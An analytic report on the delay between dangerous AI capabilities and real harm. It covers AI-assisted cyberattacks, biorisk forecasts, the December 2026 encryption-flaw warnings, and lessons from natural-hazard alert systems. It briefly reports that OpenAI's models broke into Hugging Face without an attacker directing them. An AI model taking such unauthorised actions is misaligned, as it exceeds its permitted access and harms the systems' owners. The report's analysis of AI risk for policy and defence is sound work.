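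The signatories of the August letter had predicted attacks that were "far more widespread and sophisticated". The attacks became more widespread almost at once, but the NCSC observed that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The autumn attacks therefore provide little evidence of how long it takes for an ability like that of Mythos Preview or Astra to lead to harm. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes these attacks easy to detect and may explain some of the measured rise, while the count might miss a quieter attacker with a better model.

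In 2025, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats by 2027, which appears to have happened early. In its November 2026 report, the NCSC forecast worse, calling it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* gives a period of two years for AI-powered attacks on such infrastructure.

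British intelligence analysts use a scale on which "highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90 percent. Over two years, assuming a constant hazard rate, that implies a rate of 0.8 to 1.15 a year and an average wait of 10 to 15 months. This rate is more than 50 times the 1.5 percent a year that biology experts gave for an epidemic if AI matched top virologists. Two years without an attack of this kind would be strong evidence against a forecast with such a high rate.

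On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* added a capability warning. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had solved the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, in which the designers had planted no flaw. The delay before this ability spreads had only just begun when the NCSC was reporting harm from much weaker models.

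### Forecasts and trials in biology

The most detailed estimates for biological weapons come from a 2025 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Its 46 experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46, 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 percent had a doctorate. The survey also included 22 generalists chosen for their record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

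For each of 13 capabilities, the participants imagined that AI had reached it in the first quarter of 2026 and estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median expert estimated 1.5 percent for an AI that matched top virologists. That estimate already includes about two years for the capability to spread and for somebody to use it.

OpenAI's o3 passed the virology test by April 2025, only months after the researchers collected forecasts that mostly put the capabilities between 2030 and 2040. If open models trailed in virology by the four to ten months seen on other tests, anyone could have downloaded an equally good one by early 2026. The surveyed experts' lower estimates assumed safeguards that included a law requiring the leading models to be closed, but such a law protects little once open models have the same ability.

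A second estimate, for lone attackers, comes from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which combines historical cases, expert opinion and base rates. It concludes that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, which would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so a few very large events account for most of the expected harm.

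That estimate applies if AI enables an additional 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some evidence on whether mid-2025 models met the first condition. Calculated from the trial's counts, the 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates between novices with and without language models runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so a 10-point increase is unlikely for those models and novices. However, not all the participants were science graduates, and later models give better advice.

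The two risk estimates are judgments about future attacks, and neither measures the delay between an AI capability and a biological attack. A lack of reported attacks would also be weak evidence of a long delay, both because the estimated rates are low and because a group that began when o3 came out might still be working in secret.

Defences are also incomplete. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that the United States does not legally require all private sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and that health authorities often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread.

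### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But a hospital or a bank has to retrain staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators before a new model makes much difference. If harmful uses face similar delays, a capability warning might come years before any damage.

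Biology fits this argument fairly well. An attacker needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and has to wait for each experiment to succeed or fail. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Much of a biological attack is hard to check until it is finished.

Hacking is different because an attacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked and can try again. A criminal group also doesn't need a regulator's approval and can tolerate many failures. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Chismon makes the same contrast by quoting security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems".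 Better models solve technical problems directly, but they can't make a hospital approve a software update.

Slow change among attackers therefore lengthens the delay before harm, while slow change among defenders shortens it by leaving them exposed for longer. The autumn attacks support Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on institutions, since the attackers succeeded mainly where organisations had neglected basic precautions. But the attacks do not support the inference that harm will take years to arrive. Kapoor and colleagues also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, so they are close to Toner on how to use the time available.

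### The delays that the evidence supports

For automated attacks that use known methods, the evidence supports a delay of less than a year. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out in November 2025 and February 2026, GLM-5.2 gave everyone comparable hacking ability in June, and the rise in attacks began in September. This gives a delay of 7 to 10 months, about three of them after GLM-5.2's open release. This assumes that attackers needed a model about this good. The delay was longer if weaker models were enough, and shorter if attackers bought resold access to the leading models. The Hugging Face incident shows that the delay can be almost zero when a model acts without an attacker.

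So far, there is only a lower limit on how long the ability to find new flaws in well-defended systems takes to lead to harm. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by 24 November the NCSC had seen attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses. The delay is therefore more than seven months, unless such attacks have already happened and nobody has recognised them.

The range in biology is far wider, and the starting point is disputed. The capability dates from April 2025 if o3's score on the virology test is enough to establish it, but the models of mid-2025 had not been proven able to guide a novice through the laboratory work. If the danger is real and the experts' estimate of 1.5 percent a year stays constant, there is a 7 percent chance of a large epidemic within five years and an even chance within about 46. At that rate, the harm could come within a few years or take many decades.

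## The encryption warnings of December 2026

Officials sometimes have to warn about a weakness without knowing how long it will take to cause harm. American agencies did so in the first week of December 2026, after AI companies found flaws in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The agencies announced that the flaws existed but posed no immediate, widespread threat, which many people thought was a contradiction.

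Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. RSA, which dates from 1978, probably relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and uses shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, if anyone builds one. Post-quantum cryptography is a family of newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST finalised three such methods in August 2024, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

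### Two discoveries

On 30 November, Anthropic published papers describing a new attack on lattice problems, found by an unreleased Claude model. These problems involve regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and two of the three post-quantum standards depend on them. For *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*, Shao (2026) interviewed five members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of 21 specialists that assessed the result. One of them, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University, said running the attack would take something "like a computer much larger than the observable universe". He still takes it seriously because it uses ideas that were new to cryptographers. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who co-led the team behind two of the standard algorithms, thinks researchers may improve the attack, but that it is so far from practical use that no one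 can name a breakthrough that would close the gap.

The other discovery is still secret. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The companies added that these weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

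The lattice papers therefore concern the new methods, while the secret findings concern the old ones. A flaw in the old methods is a reason to switch sooner, but anyone planning a switch would have reason to hesitate if the new methods were flawed.

### The official statements

On 2 December, the American signals intelligence agency, the NSA, advised operators of national security systems, which hold classified and other highly sensitive information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat".

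The same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. After consulting the companies, the three agencies judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question, but they still asked industry and government to upgrade "expeditiously". Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster switch that day.

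On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the post-quantum standards and told organisations to accelerate "aggressively", starting with high-risk systems. Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, also urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

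The statements contain four separate claims.

| Claim | NSA, 2 December | Three agencies, 2 December | Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | Yes, in some systems in use | Yes, in some cryptography in use | Yes, in the underlying mathematics |
| Attackers can use it now | Not addressed directly | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |
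| It may become usable | Adversaries are storing data to decrypt later | AI is evolving rapidly | AI is advancing quickly, and other laboratories exist |
| Replacement is slow | Some hardware may be difficult or impossible to update | Upgrade "expeditiously" | Own switch moved up from "several years out" to the first half of 2027 |

### A weakness is not yet an attack

The first claim is a capability warning, since AI models have proved able to find such weaknesses. The NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse confirmed it after a briefing from the NSA. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat.

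Whether attackers can use the weakness depends on how much computing the attack takes. The best published attack on a common 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 11 trillion years. If a new method cut the work to 2⁹⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need 39 years to recover one key. If a later improvement cut the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the machine would need two weeks. These reductions are invented, and no public figure exists for the real one. They illustrate how a curve can be broken in the cryptographers' sense years before anyone can read a message.

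The third claim is a forecast that attacks will improve, and none of the statements gives a date. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when they become able to. If a spy records a message in 2027 that must stay secret until 2060, and an attack becomes affordable in 2040, the message is exposed for the last 20 years of that period. Switching to better encryption in 2039 would not help, because the spy would already have a copy under the old encryption. For this kind of harm, some of the steps between capability and damage may already have happened.

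Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, carry a different risk. An attacker can't forge one until the attack works, so recording old signatures doesn't help. But many devices check signatures with a method fixed in their hardware. The NSA warned that buyers who choose the wrong hardware now may have to replace it later at great cost.

Past migrations support the claim that replacement is slow. In 2005 the NSA urged people to switch from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later it advised those who had not yet switched to save their money for quantum-resistant methods, as Steve Bellovin recounts in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). The standards for those methods took another nine years. The NSA's existing schedule requires new national security purchases to comply from 1 January 2027 and allows until the end of 2031 for the full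 switch, with some exceptions. In June 2026, an executive order moved the wider federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

Some parts of the move to post-quantum cryptography go faster. EconoTimes reports that 73 percent of the human traffic through Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, already had post-quantum encryption on 1 December. Signatures are harder to replace, because a system stays vulnerable until it no longer accepts any old ones.

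### Why the two government statements agree

The NSA used "immediately" to say when operators should act, while the three agencies used "immediate" to describe how near the threat was. Because replacement takes a long time, the agencies could ask for action now against harm that might be years away, just as a doctor can tell a patient to stop smoking today without expecting lung cancer this year. The NSA also signed both statements, so it would have been contradicting itself if they conflicted.

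The warnings also had different audiences. Bellovin points out on SMBlog that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while he does not care whether someone can read his Amazon purchase history by then. The same weakness can therefore justify an urgent switch to new encryption for a military network but only a routine update for a shop.

The agencies also denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, which left open an immediate threat to a few targets. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) suggests that the attack may be barely practical, and so too expensive for most organisations. Valsorda maintains widely used cryptographic software, but inferred this from the official texts. The companies' denial of an immediate threat "to the public" would also be true if a wealthy state could already attack a few government targets. The statements don't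 show that any state can do this, but they don't rule it out.

### How people understood the warnings

In *Confused by warnings?*, Kobie (2026) wrote that American security agencies "can't agree on whether AI is a threat to encryption". A line under the headline contrasted the government's view with that of "its own NSA", although the article listed the NSA as a co-author of the joint statement. Kobie still gave sound practical advice, which was to upgrade whether or not AI was a threat. Shao set the two statements side by side and told readers they were "not alone" if they were confused.

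Other reports changed the claims. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went beyond the NSA's statement that discoveries "impact the security" of some systems. The article also said the agency had told "everyone" to abandon compromised systems, when the advice was for operators of national security systems. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quoted no expert who thought AI had cracked modern encryption, but it began by saying that the government thought AI models were "getting closer" to doing so. The agencies had reported a discovery and had not predicted that AI would crack modern encryption.

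The lattice papers added to the confusion because they had come out two days earlier. Otto presented the NSA's advisory as following from them, and a photo caption made the same link. This was a natural guess because Anthropic was the only company that had published anything. But the papers concerned the standards that the NSA wanted people to adopt, so they could not have been the reason for the hurry. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) distinguished the two discoveries on 4 December, a day before the companies officially did.

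Experts disagreed about how alarmed to be. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his opening words, "Do not ignore this." Prince later backed off and advised people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) calls "not very clear". Soghoian reports that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the switch a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Joyce and Prince could both be right, since a serious weakness can take years of steady work to fix.

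Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Bitcoin uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to establish who may spend a coin. Some sellers may have misread the warnings, but others could have understood them and still had reason to sell. A coin's price today depends partly on whether its owner will still control it in ten years, so a weakness that nobody can use yet can reasonably lower the price.

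Soghoian's main worry is that panic will lead to a rushed migration, as large as the Y2K repairs but without the years of planning and testing. A hurried change can take down important systems, and the warning itself would then have caused harm. For an organisation that only needs to keep its secrets for a year or two, such an outage could be the larger risk.

### What clearer wording would have said

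The agencies could have put the four claims in separate sentences and said which readers each applied to. If the facts allowed it, they might have written:

> AI companies have found a mathematical weakness in some widely used encryption. We know of no attack that uses it, and we think it unlikely that anyone will carry one out in the next twelve months. Attacks will probably come to require fewer resources, but we cannot say when. Operators of national security systems should start replacing the affected encryption now, because that takes years. Most other people need only install updates as they arrive.

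This version replaces "immediate" with a period of time and "widespread" with a judgment about any attack. It names no algorithm and describes no method. It also makes a claim that events could contradict, which the original wording hardly did. Another sentence saying that the lattice papers were unrelated would have prevented three days of wrong guesses.

The agencies may have had reasons to be vague. Adversaries could use a statement about the cost of an attack to decide whether to invest in one, and officials may not have known the cost. The agencies could still have distinguished the need to act from the imminence of harm without revealing anything about the weakness.

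### Judgments that outsiders cannot check

However the warnings were worded, outsiders would have to trust the companies and the governments about the undisclosed weaknesses, both that they are real and that they are not yet dangerous. With the lattice papers, outsiders can work out for themselves that the attack is impractical. Britain's confirmation helps somewhat, but the British learned of the discovery from the NSA. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to more information if they spoke. He adds that NIST expressed confidence only about the research Anthropic had reported, and does not seem to have addressed the private disclosures.

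The advice gave some evidence of which algorithms were affected. The NSA told operators to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists, and Valsorda noticed that the missing ones included the common 256-bit curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The security expert Bruce Schneier later heard from a source he considers reliable that one of them, P-256, was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which fits Valsorda's conclusion, but Prince advised assuming that RSA was affected. Foreign intelligence services can draw the same inference as Valsorda, so withholding the algorithm's name may have protected less than intended.

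Decisions that organisations would not make lightly are also evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migrations by years, which they would be unlikely to do for a weakness they thought trivial. The NSA accepted a widely available hybrid, which combines an elliptic curve with a lattice method, after advising against hybrids. Both decisions make it more likely that the weakness is serious. They are poor evidence about whether anyone can use it today, because an organisation that expected an attack in 2030 would also want to start migrating now.

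The companies could prove more without publishing their method. If outsiders chose a key and a company recovered it, the company would have shown that its attack works. If attacking a full-size key takes too much computation, the company could attack a shorter one, and the time taken would give some idea of how much computation a full-size key would need. However, the demonstration would confirm which algorithm is weak and encourage others to look for the flaw.

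Time without visible harm will not settle the matter either, because a spy who can read encrypted messages has strong reason to hide it. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses "have always existed", and Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, already knew about them. If any government knew, the capability is older than the AI models that revealed it, and some of the harm may already have happened unseen.

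On 6 December, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the agency had already told the companies to halt such work. Soghoian adds that the proposed rules include security clearances for researchers and an NSA "first look" at findings.

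A halt might keep dangerous methods from leaking. But Anthropic and OpenAI found these weaknesses by testing what their models could do before release. Without such tests, the next capability warning about encryption would have to come from someone else, or an attack would reveal the weakness first. The two companies also argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have an interest in continuing, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

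## How volcano, weather and earthquake alerts separate state from forecast

The encryption warnings confused readers partly because the agencies used "immediate" for the danger and "immediately" for the action they wanted. People who warn about natural hazards have dealt with similar confusion for decades. A volcano can be restless for years without erupting, so volcanologists must decide whether an alert should report what the volcano is doing now, predict what it will do next, or both.

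### New Zealand's volcanic alert levels

New Zealand gives each of its volcanoes an alert level from 0 to 5 that describes its present activity. Level 0 means no signs of unrest such as unusual earthquakes or gas. Level 1 means minor unrest and level 2 moderate to heightened unrest, while levels 3, 4 and 5 mean minor, moderate and major eruptions. GeoNet, the country's hazard monitoring service, warns that "an eruption may occur at any level". Scientists publish forecasts in separate bulletins, which can give the probability of an eruption at one volcano over a stated period.

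In December 2019 the alert level at Whakaari, an island volcano also called White Island, fell while the forecast chance of another eruption rose. The volcano had been at level 2 for three weeks when it erupted on 9 December and killed 22 people. Scientists raised the level, then lowered it back to 2 on the morning of 12 December because there had been no further eruption. But the ground was shaking increasingly, and Kilgour (2019), in *Whakaari/White Island eruption*, called the situation "highly volatile". A few hours later, Deligne (2019), in *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*, gave a 50 to 60 percent chance that an eruption would reach beyond the vent area within 24 hours. The lower end of that range had been 40 percent the day before.

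On 18 December the volcano was at level 2, the same as at the start of the month, but Deligne reported that an eruption was about 100 times as likely as it had been then. Someone planning a visit needs to know the probability as well as the level. On 13 December, for example, a military team landed to recover bodies. A 55 percent chance of an eruption in 24 hours meant a 12 percent chance during a four-hour visit, if the hazard rate was constant.

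GNS Science, the institute that sets the levels, had estimated such probabilities since 2013 as part of safety procedures for its own staff. Publishing them might not have stopped the tours, since a hundredth of any probability is at most 1 percent. But a guide who went every day could have used them to work out the cumulative risk. At 0.5 percent a day, the chance of an eruption within 30 days is 14 percent.

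### Why the 2014 redesign left forecasts out

New Zealand considered including forecasts when it redesigned its volcanic alert levels in 2014. *Communicating the status of volcanic activity* (Potter, Jolly and colleagues, 2014) describes the research behind the new version. The team interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users of the levels, such as emergency managers, and Potter spent three years observing how GNS Science staff chose a level.

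Under the old system, Whakaari and other restless volcanoes stayed at level 1 until they erupted, so the level could not show that an eruption had become more likely. Scientists could report the increased likelihood in a bulletin, but some users said they often did not read bulletins when the level had not changed. These users could have missed a forecast of an imminent eruption.

The researchers identified five possible bases for a scale: visible activity, the movement of magma, the hazard to a place, the risk to society, and a mix of activity and hazard. On a risk scale, the same eruption would rate low on an uninhabited island and high in Auckland, a city of 1.4 million people on a volcanic field. Scientists and users both ranked risk last, apparently because risk is so uncertain and they had little experience with such a scale. Only 17 people took part in the ranking, but AI companies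 also prefer capability thresholds, partly because risk is hard to estimate.

Most participants wanted the levels to include forecasts. But a forecast needs a time period, and it is hard to word one that suits every volcano. Some scientists also feared losing credibility if a forecast eruption did not happen. New Zealand kept basing the levels on current activity, added a second level of unrest and listed the likely hazards at each level. Potter and colleagues concluded that scientists should state important forecasts explicitly in the bulletins and phone key users to confirm they had received them.

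Scientists consider consequences even when they assign a level on a scale of present activity. When a volcano was close to the next level, some hesitated to vote for the higher level because they feared a false alarm, while others voted for it as a precaution.

Whakaari now has no working sensors on the island. According to Eastern Bay App's *A new eruptive episode at Whakaari/White Island*, scientists can't distinguish level 1 from level 2 without them, so they keep the volcano at level 2 or above. GeoNet's bulletin *Whakaari/White Island activity limited to steam and gas emissions* (2025) explains that the level also reflects uncertainty caused by the missing data. The volcano was still at level 2 or above in August 2026, although 1XX's *Gas Emissions Continue to Decline at Whakaari as Alert Level Remains* (2026) reported no eruptive activity since March. This resembles precautionary activation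 in AI, since scientists use the higher level when they cannot rule it out.

### The argument over who should set the levels

The American scale mixes present activity with forecasts. The US Geological Survey (USGS) defines a volcano "warning" to mean that a hazardous eruption is "imminent, underway, or suspected", so someone who sees only the word can't tell whether the volcano has erupted. An "advisory" is closer to a report of present activity. When the USGS issued one for Mauna Loa in September 2015, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The art (and science) of assigning volcano alerts levels* (2015) explained that an eruption was neither imminent nor certain. Mauna Loa didn't erupt until November 2022.

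Some volcanologists think scientists should not set alert levels. Raising a level can lead to closed roads or an evacuation, so the scientist is in effect making a decision that belongs to public officials. They want scientists to publish probabilities and officials to decide what probability justifies each action. Officials could then weigh the cost of an evacuation against the expected loss without one. The same comparison applies to an AI safeguard.

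Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, reject such a strict division of roles. Drawing on 93 interviews with scientists and alert users at five American observatories, they argue that scientists have to understand what users need and users have to be able to ask how certain the scientists are. When an observatory changes an alert level, its staff phone the key agencies in a set order and discuss the reasons.

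The events at Whakaari support publishing probabilities, because level 2 alone gave no sign of a hundredfold change, but they don't show that a probability can replace a conversation. Forecast reliability also depends on the volcano. In the 1980s, scientists accurately warned of 19 of 21 explosions at Mount St Helens, which erupted in a repeating cycle. Fearnley and Beaven cite a study of larger eruptions worldwide from 1990 to 2013, in which only 30 percent of the warnings issued beforehand accurately reflected the hazard.

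### Tornado watches and warnings

American forecasters issue one alert when conditions could produce a tornado and another when someone has seen a tornado or radar has indicated one. The table combines guidance from the National Weather Service with figures from the Storm Prediction Center's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

| | Tornado watch | Tornado warning |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Conditions favour tornadoes | A spotter has seen a tornado, or radar indicates one |
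| Usual area | About 25,000 square miles | About the size of a city or small county |
| Usual duration | 4 to 8 hours | About 30 minutes |
| Advice | Review plans, check supplies and be ready to move | Go to an interior room on the lowest floor of a sturdy building |

A watch describes the state of the atmosphere, but it also contains a forecast. The Storm Prediction Center gives each watch a probability, such as the chance of two or more tornadoes somewhere in the area. The watch period is short enough that people soon learn what happened.

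The advice differs because the hourly risk to a house is much higher under a warning than under a watch. Suppose a watch carries a 60 percent chance of exactly two tornadoes, each of which damages two square miles. A house in the area then has about a 0.01 percent chance of damage over six hours. Now suppose a warning covers 400 square miles and has a 25 percent chance of being followed by one such tornado. The chance of damage to a house is then about 0.12 percent within half an hour, an hourly rate more than 150 times as high. It is reasonable to shelter for 30 minutes after a warning, but few people could shelter through every six-hour watch.

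Forecasters issue about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* gives an average lead time of 13 minutes for fiscal years 2003 to 2005. That average counts a tornado without a warning as zero minutes. Forecasters warned of 75 percent of tornadoes in 2005, so the average lead time for those was about 17 minutes.

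In the same year, 77 percent of warnings were false alarms, though that figure does not show whether people respond less after false alarms. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025) found that the service had met its false-alarm goal in nine of 12 years but consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time. A forecaster who waits for clearer evidence will issue fewer false alarms but give people less time to shelter.

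A tornado warning can combine a report of present danger with a forecast of harm because the danger precedes the harm by only minutes. Forecasters can issue a warning without a watch, and people can act on either alert without waiting for the other.

### Earthquakes at Parkfield and in the Nankai Trough

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the San Andreas Fault near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average gap was 21.8 years, which suggested the next would come in about 1988. In 1985 the US Geological Survey predicted, with about 95 percent confidence, that it would come by 1993. It came on 28 September 2004, 11 years late, on the expected stretch of fault and at the expected magnitude.

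The danger was real, but the gaps between past earthquakes, which were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, varied too much to support such a precise date. The scientists obtained a narrow range by treating the 1934 earthquake as an exception that had come early. If they had included all five gaps and assumed a normal distribution, the 95 percent range would have extended to about 2010. That range would have included the 2004 earthquake but been of little use to anyone deciding when to act. Scientists kept their instruments in place after 1993, so they recorded the 2004 earthquake in detail.

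Japan's Nankai Trough advisory of August 2024 announced a temporary rise in the probability of a great earthquake along a fault zone off the country's southern coast. The government had put the chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake there within 30 years at 70 to 80 percent, or about one in 1,000 each week if spread evenly. On 8 August a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck the zone's western end, and the Japan Meteorological Agency said the chance of a great earthquake in the following week had risen to about one in several hundred. Worldwide, six of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more had been followed within a week by a nearby earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more, a rate of about one in 240.

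The government asked people to check their supplies and escape routes but otherwise carry on with daily life. Many took further precautions. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia, a railway company slowed some bullet trains, and shoppers stocked up on water and rice. The resort of Shirahama closed its beaches at the height of the holiday season, and its hotels lost bookings.

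The advisory ended on 15 August without a great earthquake, as about 239 in 240 such advisories would. The quiet week is therefore almost no evidence of whether the advisory was justified. The low probability also does not show that Shirahama was wrong to close its beaches, since a tsunami could arrive within minutes. But the advisory did little to help businesses decide how much disruption to accept in response to a rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.4 percent.

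### Climate tipping points

Climate scientists face a similar problem with tipping points, where gradual change pushes part of the climate system into a different state. The Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north could collapse this way. As such a system loses stability, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, its fluctuations grow, and each measurement becomes more like the one before.

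In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen looked for these signs in sea-surface temperatures since 1870. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range from 2025 to 2095. Researchers have to assume how the loss of stability will continue in order to get a date from it, and small differences in that assumption change the date a great deal.

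Suppose a system's recovery rate was 1.0 a century ago and the system tips when the rate reaches zero. The table gives the time left before tipping for three possible measurements of today's rate. The middle column assumes the rate falls in a straight line. The last column assumes the square of the rate does, as in the simplest mathematical model of a tipping point under steadily growing pressure.

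| Recovery rate today | Years left if the rate falls steadily | Years left if its square falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 426 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 178 |
| 0.7 | 233 | 96 |

The system is losing stability in every row, but the estimates run from 96 to 900 years. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues raised this kind of objection to dated estimates in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024). They examined the assumptions about how tipping works, the use of surface temperature as a stand-in for the circulation, and gaps in the old temperature records. When they allowed for these uncertainties, the estimated date of collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065.

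Because of that range, the temperature record can't give a useful date for a collapse, even if the signs of instability are sound. An early collapse is still possible. Forecasts of AI capabilities that extend a trend in test scores to a threshold have the same weakness, because they depend on the shape of the curve and on how well the test represents the capability.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers could follow New Zealand's example by publishing a capability level and a separate forecast of harm over a stated period. They would also have to make sure people read the forecast. Users of New Zealand's alerts skipped bulletins when the alert level stayed the same. OpenAI has rated successive models High in biology, and an unchanged rating similarly gives readers little reason to open a long system card.

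A combined alert like the tornado warning suits an AI system that is already acting dangerously. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, harm followed capability almost immediately, and separate statements about each would have wasted time. Separate statements better suit a model that might help someone make a biological weapon years from now, which is more like a restless volcano.

People who forecast harm from AI have far less experience to draw on. Tornado forecasters can check thousands of warnings a year, and Japan could base its advisory on 1,437 earlier earthquakes. AI-enabled epidemics have no comparable record, so an estimate of their probability can look as precise as Japan's but rest mostly on judgment. Routine cyberattacks are an exception, because they are common enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes.

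Natural hazards also don't react to warnings. Announcing that a volcano is restless can lead people to evacuate, but it doesn't affect whether the volcano erupts. A warning about AI can change the danger itself, because it can lead defenders to repair flaws and can also show attackers what to look for.

Volcanic unrest eventually subsides, and scientists can then lower the alert level. AI capabilities don't fade, and nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A scale based only on the most capable AI in the world would therefore almost never go down, even if defences improved enough to make harm less likely.

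AI developers, unlike volcanologists, also partly control the hazard they report. They can delay training, restrict access or add safeguards, so a company that predicts it will cross a threshold by next spring is partly describing its own plans. The company also has a financial interest in the model it is assessing, whereas GNS Science has none in an eruption. Outside testers therefore need enough access to check the capability, and the company should state which of its own decisions the forecast depends on.

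## What dated predictions do to the credibility of warnings

The Parkfield earthquake came 11 years late, but the fault was as dangerous as seismologists had thought. A missed date can damage forecasters' credibility even when they are right about the danger, and many of the best-known public warnings about AI contain a date or gained one as other people repeated them.

### Warnings that give no date

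In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The signatories gave no date or probability and did not claim that any existing model was dangerous. Their sentence is a recommendation, though it makes sense only if the risk is more than negligible. Years without a catastrophe can't refute the recommendation. A critic would have to argue that extinction is practically impossible, or that the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

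Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the outcome of building smarter-than-human AI, but not when it will arrive. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on their book's website, they write that many people will claim to know the date, but that "nobody knows right now". Their forecast of harm is conditional, as in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it is untested because nobody has built such an AI.

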